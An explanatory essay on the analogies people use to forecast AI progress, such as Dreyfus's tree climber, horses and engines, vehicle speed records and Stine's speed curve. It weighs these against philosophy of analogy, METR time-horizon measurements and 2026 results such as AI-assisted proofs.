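# Analogies for AI progress and whether incremental gains can produce qualitative change

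## What these analogies argue about

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason by comparing it with something more familiar, such as a vehicle, an animal or a child at school. AI systems improve in small steps, and each step looks much like the one before it. Most of these comparisons are about whether enough such steps produce a new kind of ability, or a new kind of effect on the world, or only more of the same.

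Two analogies show how far apart the answers can be. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress in their field as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a sceptic, objected in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that by this standard a man who climbed a tree could report progress towards the moon. The rival analogy compares AI to the engines that replaced horses. Engines improved slowly, and people went on using horses for a long time, but they gave horses up quickly once engines were good enough. Those who draw this comparison expect AI to keep improving at an ordinary pace and still displace human work abruptly.

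### How an argument from analogy works

Neither line is yet an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the usual form of an argument from analogy: a source S, the familiar case, resembles a target T, the case in question, in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T also has Q or something similar. The premises do not guarantee the conclusion, and how strongly they support it varies enormously.

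The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy in a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The rows show where the two cases match, and the columns show how the features within each case are related, including which cause which. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These features match across the rows, but Reid had no evidence for a causal relation within the column, that a moon or a spin makes a planet habitable, so the matches gave little reason to expect life.

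Hesse also worked with three groups of features, whose names come from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the list of known likenesses, the negative analogy is the list of known differences, and the neutral analogy holds the features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The disputed feature Q always belongs to the neutral analogy, since otherwise nobody would need to argue for it. For Dreyfus's tree the table looks roughly like this:

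| | Climbing towards the moon (source) | Improving AI programs (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Every metre climbed is a metre nearer | New programs do things that earlier ones could not |
| Negative analogy | People know how tall trees are and how far off the moon is | Nobody has an agreed measure of the distance left |
| Neutral analogy | Trees have a top, and better climbing does not get past it | Do the present methods have a top? |

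Each analogy depends on a claim that is still in dispute. Comparing AI progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon will seem apt to a reader who already thinks the methods of the day have a ceiling, but it gives a reader who doubts this no reason to agree. The same is true of the comparison with horses, which engines replaced. Engines improved steadily, as AI has, but horses did a narrower range of work than people do. Whether AI will reach a level at which employers can replace people with it has yet to be shown.

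*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Objecting that an AI is nothing like a horse therefore doesn't refute the analogy. A good objection has to dispute the relation, for instance by denying that workers stand still while the machines improve.

Some analogies are strong enough to calculate with. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure from water running through pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Few analogies for AI have that kind of mathematical basis, so they are better used to suggest hypotheses that can then be tested, as happened in pharmacology. In 1934 Schaumann noticed that meperidine made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain,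 and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. An analogy can also mislead researchers. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated glowing atoms as tuning forks and searched their light for harmonic patterns, until quantum theory supplied an entirely different explanation.

### Quantity into quality

An incremental gain is a small improvement in a measured quantity, of the same kind as earlier improvements, such as a car going slightly faster or a program answering two more questions out of a hundred. A qualitative change is a new kind of ability or effect, rather than more of an existing one.

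The idea that incremental gains can produce qualitative change is an old one in philosophy. In *Science of Logic*, Hegel wrote that a thing's quantity can vary within a range without changing what the thing is, until it reaches a point where the quality changes. He called a series of such points a nodal line. He held that the change in quality is a leap, even when the change in quantity is gradual.

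Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels turned this into a law of nature and history. In *Anti-Dühring*, he cites water, which stays liquid as it warms and turns to steam at 100 °C. He also cites Marx's argument that money can serve as capital only above a minimum sum. In Marx's example, an employer with two workers lives no better than they do, and needs eight to live twice as well and still reinvest half of the surplus. Engels's other example is Napoleon's description of the Mamelukes, who were superb riders but lacked discipline. According to Napoleon, two Mamelukes were more than a match for three French cavalrymen, a hundred Mamelukes were equal to a hundred Frenchmen, and three hundred Frenchmen could generally beat three hundred Mamelukes.

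These examples work in different ways, though Engels put them all under one law. Water at a given pressure boils at a fixed temperature. In the cavalry example, the advantage passed from one side to the other because discipline counted for more as the numbers grew. Against a different opponent, this would have happened at a different number.

Engels used the law more carefully than people who borrow the slogan tend to. His opponent Eugen Dühring had mocked Marx for deducing that money becomes capital because quantity turns into quality. Engels replied that Marx had first shown from the economics that money must reach a minimum sum to become capital, and only then noted that this agreed with Hegel. On that reading, nobody can cite the law as evidence that another quantity, such as the size of an AI model, has a nodal point. Engels also held in *Dialectics of Nature* that these points differ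 from case to case. Each liquid has its own boiling point, and the platinum wire of a lamp needs a definite minimum current before it glows, so each point has to be found by investigating the particular case.

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson gave the idea its best-known modern form. He accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that anyone who knows those laws can work out what large collections of matter will do. His simplest illustration is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still. Theory implies that it must invert eventually, but nobody had observed it doing so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms never inverts, so it stays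 left- or right-handed. The same laws govern every molecule in the series, yet sugar has a lasting handedness that makes no sense for ammonia.

Anderson added that physicists had all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity for thirty years before they explained it. If large AI models are at all like this, someone who understands a small model perfectly could still be badly wrong about a large one, and could as easily expect too much of it as too little. Anderson acknowledged that there may be no useful parallel between his simple physical cases and the truly complex biological and cultural ones.

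### Four routes to a qualitative change

Engels's mixed bag of examples is a reason to keep the mechanisms apart. At least four matter for AI.

A threshold is a value of a quantity at which behaviour changes in kind. For example, increasing the current through a platinum wire only makes it warmer until the current reaches the minimum needed for the wire to give light. Forecasters can learn little from measurements below a threshold about where it lies or whether it exists, and they need a theory of the system to know.

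Steady improvement can abruptly change an outcome when one system overtakes another, even if the improving system doesn't change how it behaves. If a haulage firm cuts its price a little every year while its only rival never changes its own, the firm wins no contracts until its price drops below the rival's, and then it wins nearly all of them. This route to qualitative change is the easiest to forecast, provided that one can measure both the rate of improvement and the rival's position.

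Sometimes progress continues only because one technology replaces another that works differently. Artificial light kept getting cheaper long after candles had stopped improving much, because gas and then electric lamps took over. A chart of the price of light can look smooth across the switch, which makes it easy to miss that better candles would never have been enough.

The remaining route is feedback, where progress speeds up further progress. For example, accurate lathes can cut the parts for more accurate lathes. Such a loop can accelerate or die out, depending on whether the help each improvement gives to the next outweighs the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

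A jump can also be an artefact of measurement. A high-jumper who gains a centimetre a month may fail at a fixed bar for a year and then clear it. A record that lists only passes and failures will show a sudden new ability. This resembles overtaking, but the two differ in how much depends on clearing the bar. If the bar were the top of a prison wall, the last centimetre would determine whether the jumper could escape.

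The tree and horse analogies illustrate different routes among these, so they do not directly contradict each other. The climber can reach the moon only through a change of mechanism, and Dreyfus thought the hardest parts of AI would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. The horse analogy is about overtaking, and a method could overtake people at many jobs yet still be unable to reach some other goal.

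### The vocabulary of AI progress

The AI systems at issue today are mostly language models, programs that learn from a vast amount of writing to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Scaling means building these models with more computing power, more data and more adjustable internal numbers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do, but writers set the threshold differently, so two forecasts of its arrival may refer to different events.

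Benchmark percentages are hard to relate to anything outside the benchmark. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, therefore grades tasks by how long skilled people take over them. An AI's 50% time horizon, as Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it, is the length of software task, in human working time, at which the AI has an even chance of success. The standard calculation fits a curve through the AI's successes and failures:

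p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, p is one half, so a model with a five-hour horizon fails half of its five-hour tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of about five hours. If b were 1, such a model would succeed at 83% of one-hour tasks and 17% of 25-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long a model can run on its own. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that estimates for the newest models are noisy, because the test suite has few very long tasks and testers have often guessed how long those take people.

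Fithian recomputed the time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take humans between two minutes and half an hour were almost equally hard for AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. An AI whose underlying ability rose at a constant rate would seem to improve suddenly in the shorter range.

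### What AI can do in December 2026

Many of the best-known analogies date from when AI could do far less than it can now. In March 2026 Cotra reported a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, puts the recent doubling time at three to four months. Williams, who is sceptical of the fastest forecasts, also notes that AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software during the year. In 2022 a group of forecasters with strong records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with the help of an advanced model. A dispute over credit followed, as Harrison Dupré recounts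 in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its estimated value. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, and by his own account an idea from Claude was decisive near the end. He published the result as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, and Faisal (2026), in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*, quotes their "full confidence" that it is correct.

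These abilities are uneven. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for METR on work relevant to AI research and development, including tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the results from MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers get their largest gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward the model for correct ones. It is unclear how far those gains carry over to work that is harder to check, and several of the analogies are in effect guesses about this.

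There is now some evidence of feedback. METR studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. According to Williams's summary, it found that the company's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate for a year, and that AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators disclose that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, and that much of it was open to more than one plausible interpretation.

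## Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Dreyfus's man in the tree is the oldest of the well-known sceptical analogies for AI, and it grew out of an argument about machine translation. In the early 1950s researchers worked out how a computer could translate Russian by looking up each word in a stored dictionary, and many thought that a working translator was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who organised a conference on the subject in 1952, came to disagree. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gave the example "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for his toy box. Readers know that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a fountain pen. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out. The computer would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary,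 and he thought the idea of giving it one was hardly worth discussing.

He also explained why his colleagues were so hopeful. He estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence has a few tens of thousands of possible translations if seven or eight of its words have only one English rendering and the rest have more than one. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four cuts these to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which looks like nearly the whole job. Bar-Hillel called this an example of the "80% fallacy", a term he took from earlier writers on translation. He thought that the last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and that no amount of effort would complete the final few per cent.

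In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he added a calculation showing why translation speed was the wrong thing to measure. A good translator needed up to two hours for a page of Russian science, and a computer would need about a minute. But if a hundred scientists read the page, and each needs twelve minutes for the computer's clumsy English instead of six for the translator's, the computer saves at most two hours of translating and adds ten hours of reading.

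Hubert Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that hired Hubert to assess its AI research (Brey, 2001). He presented his assessment in a talk there in August 1964 and published it in December 1965. Dreyfus quoted Bar-Hillel's judgement that the many problems already solved in machine translation were "just the simplest ones", and he found the same pattern in chess and theorem proving. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960, a chess program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice.

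In the 1965 version the climber is a man, but later retellings credit Stuart Dreyfus with a version in which a monkey climbs the tree. The origin of the name "first-step fallacy" is harder to trace. It refers to treating early success as evidence that the same path leads to the final goal. Hubert Dreyfus attributed the name to Bar-Hillel in 2012, but it appears in neither of the articles described above, where the closest term is the "80% fallacy". By 2012 Hubert Dreyfus had also replaced the tree with a hill, whose climber expects to reach the sky by continuing to climb.

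### What the argument has to assume

Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A measured quantity, such as height or a test score, is improving.
2. Reaching the goal takes a mechanism that the present method lacks and will not acquire by getting better.
3. The measured quantity can go on improving whether or not that mechanism is missing.
4. So the improvement gives no reason to expect that the present method will reach the goal.

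People use the analogy to argue for two conclusions. The modest one is that improvement alone does not show that the goal is within reach, which requires only that premise 2 might be true for all anyone knows. The ambitious one is that the present path does not lead to the goal, which requires premise 2 to be true. Anyone who argues for the ambitious conclusion about AI must name an ability that the goal requires and that present methods cannot reach, however far developers push them. They should also explain why benchmark scores would keep rising without that ability.

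Dreyfus wanted the ambitious conclusion and tried to meet these demands. He argued that people use information that they never make explicit. A chess master notices an undefended rook without checking the pieces one by one, and starts to calculate only after something about the board has drawn attention to that corner. He thought digital computers can use only what someone has spelled out for them. His example of the hidden gap was betting on horses. A program that knew each horse's age, jockey and past results might beat the average gambler. But the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, or the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, and nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. This weakness would not show in the program's average winnings until an unlisted fact decided a race.

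He also compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and concluded that gold would follow. Dreyfus conceded more here than with the tree, pointing out that people did eventually get gold from lead, once they had given up alchemy and worked at the level of the atomic nucleus. The goal was achievable, but the alchemists' early success was very little evidence of how or when it would be reached.

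Two later variants complicate premise 3. In the blog post *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, someone climbs Everest as a start on a trip to the moon, though the summit is only about 1/43,000 of the way there. One commenter replied that Everest would still make a good launch site, since the air is thinner, gravity is slightly weaker and the equator is reasonably near. Progress made by the wrong method can therefore still be useful to the right one. Chiusano (2017), writing about progress in general, compares Bob, who counts his upward steps on a tall hill, with Alice, who has only a pile of metal parts to show for her time until she finishes her aeroplane and flies to the foot of the tallest mountain. A bad measure can hide progress as easily as it can hide the lack of it, so distrust of benchmarks is not by itself a reason to expect AI to advance slowly.

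### Wings and rockets

The fullest version of the analogy comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (about 2020). Brooks says he held his view first and then looked for an analogy to fit it. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to the balloons, kites and gliders that first got people into the air. Around 2010, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, did for AI what a light enough engine did for aviation. Powered flight then changed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects AI to have effects on that scale. He also expects engineers to replace deep learning as they replaced the engines of 1903. He compares human-level intelligence to the moon, which no improvement to winged aircraft will reach. Getting there will take rockets, which work on different principles.

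Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is. Two hundred years ago, he argues, nobody could have made a convincing case either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the moon, because nobody yet understood how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the pull of the Earth. The answer also depends on an accident of size. Among planets of equal density, the speed needed to orbit just above the surface rises in proportion to the diameter, while the mass of the rocket grows exponentially with that speed:

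starting mass / final mass = e^(v/u)

Here v is the speed the rocket must reach and u is the speed of its exhaust. Burning hydrogen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, and orbiting the Earth takes about 7.9. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb, the rocket's mass at launch must be six times its final mass. On a planet twice as wide, it must be 36 times the final mass, and on one four times as wide, Brooks's other example, about 1,300 times. The final mass still has to include the engines and tanks. Chemical rockets would work on the first planet and be close to hopeless on the last, and someone who knew the exhaust speed but not the planet's size couldn't tell which case they were in.

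This seems right about how little anyone can know in advance, but it weakens the rest of Brooks's case. He is sure that winged aircraft will not reach the moon. Real aircraft can't because wings need air and the air runs out, but Brooks does not name anything deep learning needs that will run out. If researchers are as ignorant about human-level intelligence as he thinks, they also don't know how close present methods come to it.

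A reader of Brooks's post raised a different objection, that there may be many useful partial minds between today's AI and a human mind, whereas there is nothing of interest between the Earth and the moon. The reader preferred a comparison with chemists, who learned to make increasingly complex biological molecules after others had said this would require a vital force. The reader allowed that useful halfway points could mislead people into building longer ladders, but they could also supply parts for the eventual rocket.

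### Papert's rebuttal

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered Dreyfus at length and with little courtesy. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) separated three claims: that computers have some limit, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit was near. He argued that the first is useless to researchers unless someone can locate the limit. He thought the second rested on old papers and a mistaken idea of progress. As aviation matured, its engineers moved from building whole aeroplanes to solving specialised problems, and an outsider who counted only finished aeroplanes would have mistaken this for stagnation.

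Papert's best argument was about quantity. Dreyfus had put checkers among the games that computers could master and chess among those they mostly could not, because the number of possible continuations grows so fast in chess. Dreyfus granted that this was a difference in degree but thought that in practice it became a difference in kind. Papert took 30 as a plausible number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 for checkers. Looking six moves ahead then involves 30^6, or 729 million, sequences in chess and 7^6, or about 118,000, in checkers. The difference is a factor of roughly 6,000, which is large for any one computer but small compared with a few decades of improvement in computers. Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory had room for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". He also thought that asking whether computers can play chess, yes or no, came close to begging the question,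 since some computers could already play to some degree.

Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged a game in which Dreyfus lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus replied that he had been describing the facts at the time, not making a prediction. Papert thought this left Dreyfus in a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program wasn't a significant development, then the supposed boundary was above the level at which most people play. If it was, then Dreyfus's way of finding boundaries had failed the first time anyone could test it.

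In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Stager and Martinez point to Papert's distinction between a Turing barrier, which is a mathematical limit on what any computer can do, and a theory barrier, which is a limit on what people currently understand and can change. They argue that Dreyfus repeatedly mistook theory barriers for Turing barriers. One of their examples is face recognition, which once looked permanently out of reach. That seems fair, and it counts heavily against the ambitious conclusion. It counts less against the modest one, because failing to find a barrier doesn't show that there is none.

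Critics often object that the tree analogy assumes what it is meant to prove. The objection is too hasty when aimed at Dreyfus himself, because he gave separate reasons for premise 2, although some of them have aged badly. It does hold against anyone who uses the analogy without those reasons.

### How much of a new method, and how soon

In 2025 many researchers accepted something like premise 2. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran for a panel on the future of AI research, about three quarters of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Their answers depend a good deal on what each respondent counted as a current approach, and they don't indicate how long a better approach would take to arrive.

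The blogger Scott Alexander took up that second question in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a "new paradigm", meaning a change of basic method, and asks how big a change it has to be. His list of past steps, with the gaps worked out, looks like this:

| Date | Step | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | |
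| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron, a network with intermediate layers | About 8 to 17 |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | 43 |
| 2017 | The transformer, the network design behind today's language models | 7 |
| 2022 | Training on human ratings, which made chatbots practical | 5 |
| 2024 | Letting a model reason at length before it answers | 2 |

Prominent sceptics place the wrong turn fairly late on this list. Alexander reads the AI researcher Yann LeCun as thinking that AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as wanting to combine deep learning with something else. The missing step would then be about as big as the one in 2017 or the one in 2010. To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has gone on for t years will probably go on for about t more. One standard form of the rule is

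chance of waiting more than x further years = t / (t + x)

Setting this to one half gives x = t, and setting it to three quarters gives x = t/3. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so the rule gives even odds of an equally large step within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For a step as large as deep learning, the same odds apply at sixteen years and a little over five. Alexander concludes that even people who think language models are a dead end should put a 25% chance on the missing paradigm arriving within three to five years.

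The rule is more informative than it looks, but it is weak evidence. Someone who used it in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have given even odds of another major step by 1985. On Alexander's list, the next one came in 2010. The formula gave about a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this does not refute it, but a rule that spreads probability over such a wide range of dates cannot rule much out. The estimate also assumes that one step will be enough. If steps arrive at random at a steady but unknown rate, the chance of getting two of them within x years is (x / (t + x))². With t at nine, the chance within three years drops from 25% to about 6%, and the even-odds date moves from nine years away to about 22. Nobody knows how many steps are missing, and that number affects the forecast more than anything else in the calculation.

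Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than the rule suggests, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI is starting to help them. He also expects a new method to produce results quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building bigger systems, and the computers for that now exist. His argument holds only if the new method runs well on the same computers, which Dreyfus, for one, would have denied.

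His other argument, which doesn't depend on Lindy's Law, is that AI companies have little reason to look hard for a new paradigm while the old one still produces gains. If the gains stop, he argues, the companies will try the proposals they already have, and progress will resume from where it left off. Vehicle speed records kept rising in a similar way as one type of engine replaced another. But the long gap before 2010 shows that a field can also go decades without the step it needs, though the field then had far less money and computing power than today's AI companies.

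Commenters at Astral Codex Ten questioned what counts as the goal. One said the missing piece was continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after release. Another doubted that AGI was the right threshold to worry about, arguing that if AI can replace most office workers, it matters little that it cannot write a convincing sequel to *The Lord of the Rings*. Brooks's aeroplanes support that point, since they changed the world without leaving the atmosphere.

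### How the sceptics' examples have fared

Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box and the pen is the oldest test case, and current language models have no trouble with it. He was therefore wrong that no imaginable program could interpret it. He was right, though, that larger dictionaries would not be enough and that a translator needs wide knowledge of the world. Today's systems got that knowledge by learning from enormous amounts of text. In 1962 he had dismissed the use of learning machines for translation as premature at best.

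AI has overtaken more recent sceptics' examples much faster. *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson in an online course by Bergstrom and West from around the start of 2025, describes the fallacy as the belief that surprisingly large recent progress makes even greater progress inevitable. Its opening list of excuses begins with the claim that language models can't do maths yet but will only get better. Within the year an AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in November 2026 Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude is a general-purpose model, although Bergstrom and West had advised that a narrower one would probably do better at any specific task.

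They also warned that developers would soon run short of human writing and train models on the output of other models. They compared this to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit*, then copying the copy, a hundred times. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output does degrade it. But developers found they could also reward a model for answers that a computer had checked, and a correct proof is equally good training material whether a person or a model wrote it.

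That could be seen as either a better ladder or a new kind of vehicle. A sceptic can fairly say that predicting text was not enough and that the big gains in mathematics needed a further method. An optimist can reply that this method arrived within a couple of years and that developers applied it to the same language models. They can both be right, so premise 2 can be true of a method and still be a poor guide to when progress will come.

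Other items on their list have held up better. Bergstrom and West quote the writer Ted Chiang on self-driving cars that hit an overturned lorry because their training data contained so few overturned lorries. Companies now run taxis with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff still advise the cars when they encounter something they cannot interpret. Models still invent facts. The claim that language models could not write scientific papers has partly held up, because designing a useful study takes judgement that no program can check, and models did badly when METR asked them to design tests.

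The modest conclusion matters most for work of this kind. Developers can measure gains in mathematics and coding precisely, but those gains are weak evidence of how well models do on tasks that nobody can score automatically. The lesson opens with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The forecast period has a year left, but according to METR's evidence, public models in 2026 still fell short of the forecast on work that calls for judgement.

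## Vehicle speed records

People often respond to better AI test scores by saying that a faster car never becomes a plane. The saying has no well-known author, and it makes much the same point as Dreyfus's tree, that a method can keep improving and still lack what the goal requires. People have measured vehicle speeds for two centuries, so we can check this comparison against the record.

An incremental gain can be necessary for a new ability without being sufficient for it, as early cars show. A Mercedes of 1901 could reach 47 miles per hour, while the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, two years later, could reach about 30. Cars were therefore fast enough to fly before the first aeroplane flew, but they lacked wings, and more speed would not have given them any. Speed still mattered, because a wing produces very little lift until air moves over it quickly.

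The blog post *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use*, from 2026, makes a related argument about the ceiling on cars themselves. It sets engine power beside top speed. The first Benz had three quarters of a horsepower and reached 10 mph, a Duesenberg of 1927 had 265 and reached 119, and the Yangwang U9 Xtreme has about 3,000 and has reached 308. Air resistance accounts for most of this pattern. Drag rises with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it is drag multiplied by speed, so

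power needed ∝ speed³

Doubling a car's top speed takes about eight times the power. The Yangwang is 2.6 times as fast as the Duesenberg, which by this rule should take about 17 times the power. It has only 11 times as much, presumably because it is better streamlined.

The post argues that language models have reached the same part of the curve, where more computing power improves them little and good training data is running out. It adds that most users wouldn't notice further gains, just as a commuter on a road with a 65 mph limit gains nothing from a car that can do 170. This argument fits mathematics poorly, since models made large gains there that same year, though it may hold for tasks like writing polite emails. The cube rule for cars also follows from physics, and nobody has derived a similar rule for how useful a model becomes as it gets larger.

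### The speed of orbit

Higher speed did once produce a qualitative change, when vehicles became fast enough to orbit the Earth. If the Earth had no air, a shell fired horizontally from a mountain would fall about 4.9 metres in the first second, however fast it was travelling. Because the Earth is round, the ground beneath the shell also drops by 4.9 metres over a distance of 7.9 kilometres. A shell travelling at 7.9 kilometres per second would therefore be in orbit, falling continuously without getting any nearer to the ground.

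The general formula comes from setting the acceleration needed to stay on a circle, v²/R, equal to the acceleration due to gravity, g:

v = √(gR) = √(9.81 × 6,371,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

Here R is the Earth's radius in metres. The answer is about 17,700 mph.

Orbital speed is a threshold on a smooth scale. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at the best angle lands about 5,300 kilometres away if it starts at 6 kilometres per second, and about 8,900 kilometres away at 7. At 7.9, it can orbit the Earth without coming down. Isaac Newton understood this in the seventeenth century because he had a theory of gravity, but someone who had only watched shells land might not have guessed it.

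The car and orbit analogies draw on the same history, though they seem to support opposite conclusions. No car or aeroplane with an air-breathing engine reached orbit, but vehicles as a group did, because engineers kept replacing one kind with another. Whether AI resembles a car therefore depends partly on what "AI" includes. It is easier to argue that today's language models will stall than that everything researchers may build in the next twenty years will.

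### Stine's curve

In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine reports that staff at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research graphed the highest speeds that people and their machines had reached as of 1953. They wanted to convince others that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should prepare for it. By his account, the curve pointed to orbital speed late in 1957 and the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957.

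Stine's text is an excerpt from a longer article that Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, dates to May 1961. In it he scolded his fellow writers for being too cautious about the future. He started his speed curve with people on foot, at 4 mph walking and 10 running, and continued through horses at 30 mph, a train that reached 128 mph in 1905, and aeroplanes that passed the speed of sound in 1947. He noticed that each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, and that the next rise came from a vehicle built on a new concept. Together, these stacked S-curves, as people now call them, formed a line that kept getting steeper.

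He expected people to reach orbital speed in 1961. He also wrote that the curve predicted "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and worried that this might be too conservative. Yuri Gagarin reached orbital speed in April 1961.

The arithmetic shows how one curve can give both answers. On graph paper with a logarithmic scale for speed, growth by a constant percentage makes a straight line. Stine's line still bent upwards on such paper. Growth of that kind can have doublings that come closer and closer together, so that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. A simple formula that behaves this way is

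speed = C / (1982 − year)^n

Stine gave no formula of his own. For this formula to match the 128 mph train in 1905 and orbital speed in 1961, n must be about 3.8. It then gives roughly 109,000 mph for 1969 and passes the speed of light in 1980. The Apollo 10 astronauts reached 24,791 mph in 1969, less than a quarter of the speed the formula gives for that year.

Kevin Kelly's Technium essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* judges the 1953 graph much more favorably. It points out that even enthusiasts had expected a moon landing around the year 2000, and concludes that "the curve was right". The forecast for Sputnik looks impressive, although Stine described it only after the event. The forecast for crewed orbit is less impressive. An editor's note to his article records that *Look* magazine, which pooled the opinions of experts, had said in January 1960 that people would be in orbit by the end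 of 1961 and on the moon between 1967 and 1969. Two years earlier the magazine had put crewed orbit in the 1970s, and Stine had guessed 1967. The experts' first date was too late, but they corrected it and did not also predict infinite speed, as the curve did.

Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, objects that the curve combines several unrelated histories. He notes that athletes also keep breaking records, but nobody concludes that someone will eventually run a mile in a tenth of a second. He adds that infinite speed is physically impossible and that even approaching the speed of light takes enormous energy. Bringing a 100-ton ship to 99.99% of the speed of light would take as much energy as well over a hundred million megatons of TNT. Stine had an answer of sorts to the energy problem in another of his curves, which projected that each person would control the sun's entire output by 1981.

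Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would build such a vehicle. He wrote that such a curve may show what to expect but not how it will happen, and he inferred that a major scientific breakthrough must be on its way. This inference fails because the curve showed only that engineers had found a new mechanism each time an old one levelled off, not whether another mechanism existed.

The crewed speed record has rarely been challenged since. In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the moon on NASA's Artemis II, the first crew to return from there since 1972. According to collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026), they returned at about 24,664 mph, 127 mph short of the record Apollo 10 set in 1969. IFLScience's *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records* reports that the crew had seemed likely to beat that record until problems with an earlier heat shield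 led NASA to choose a gentler return.

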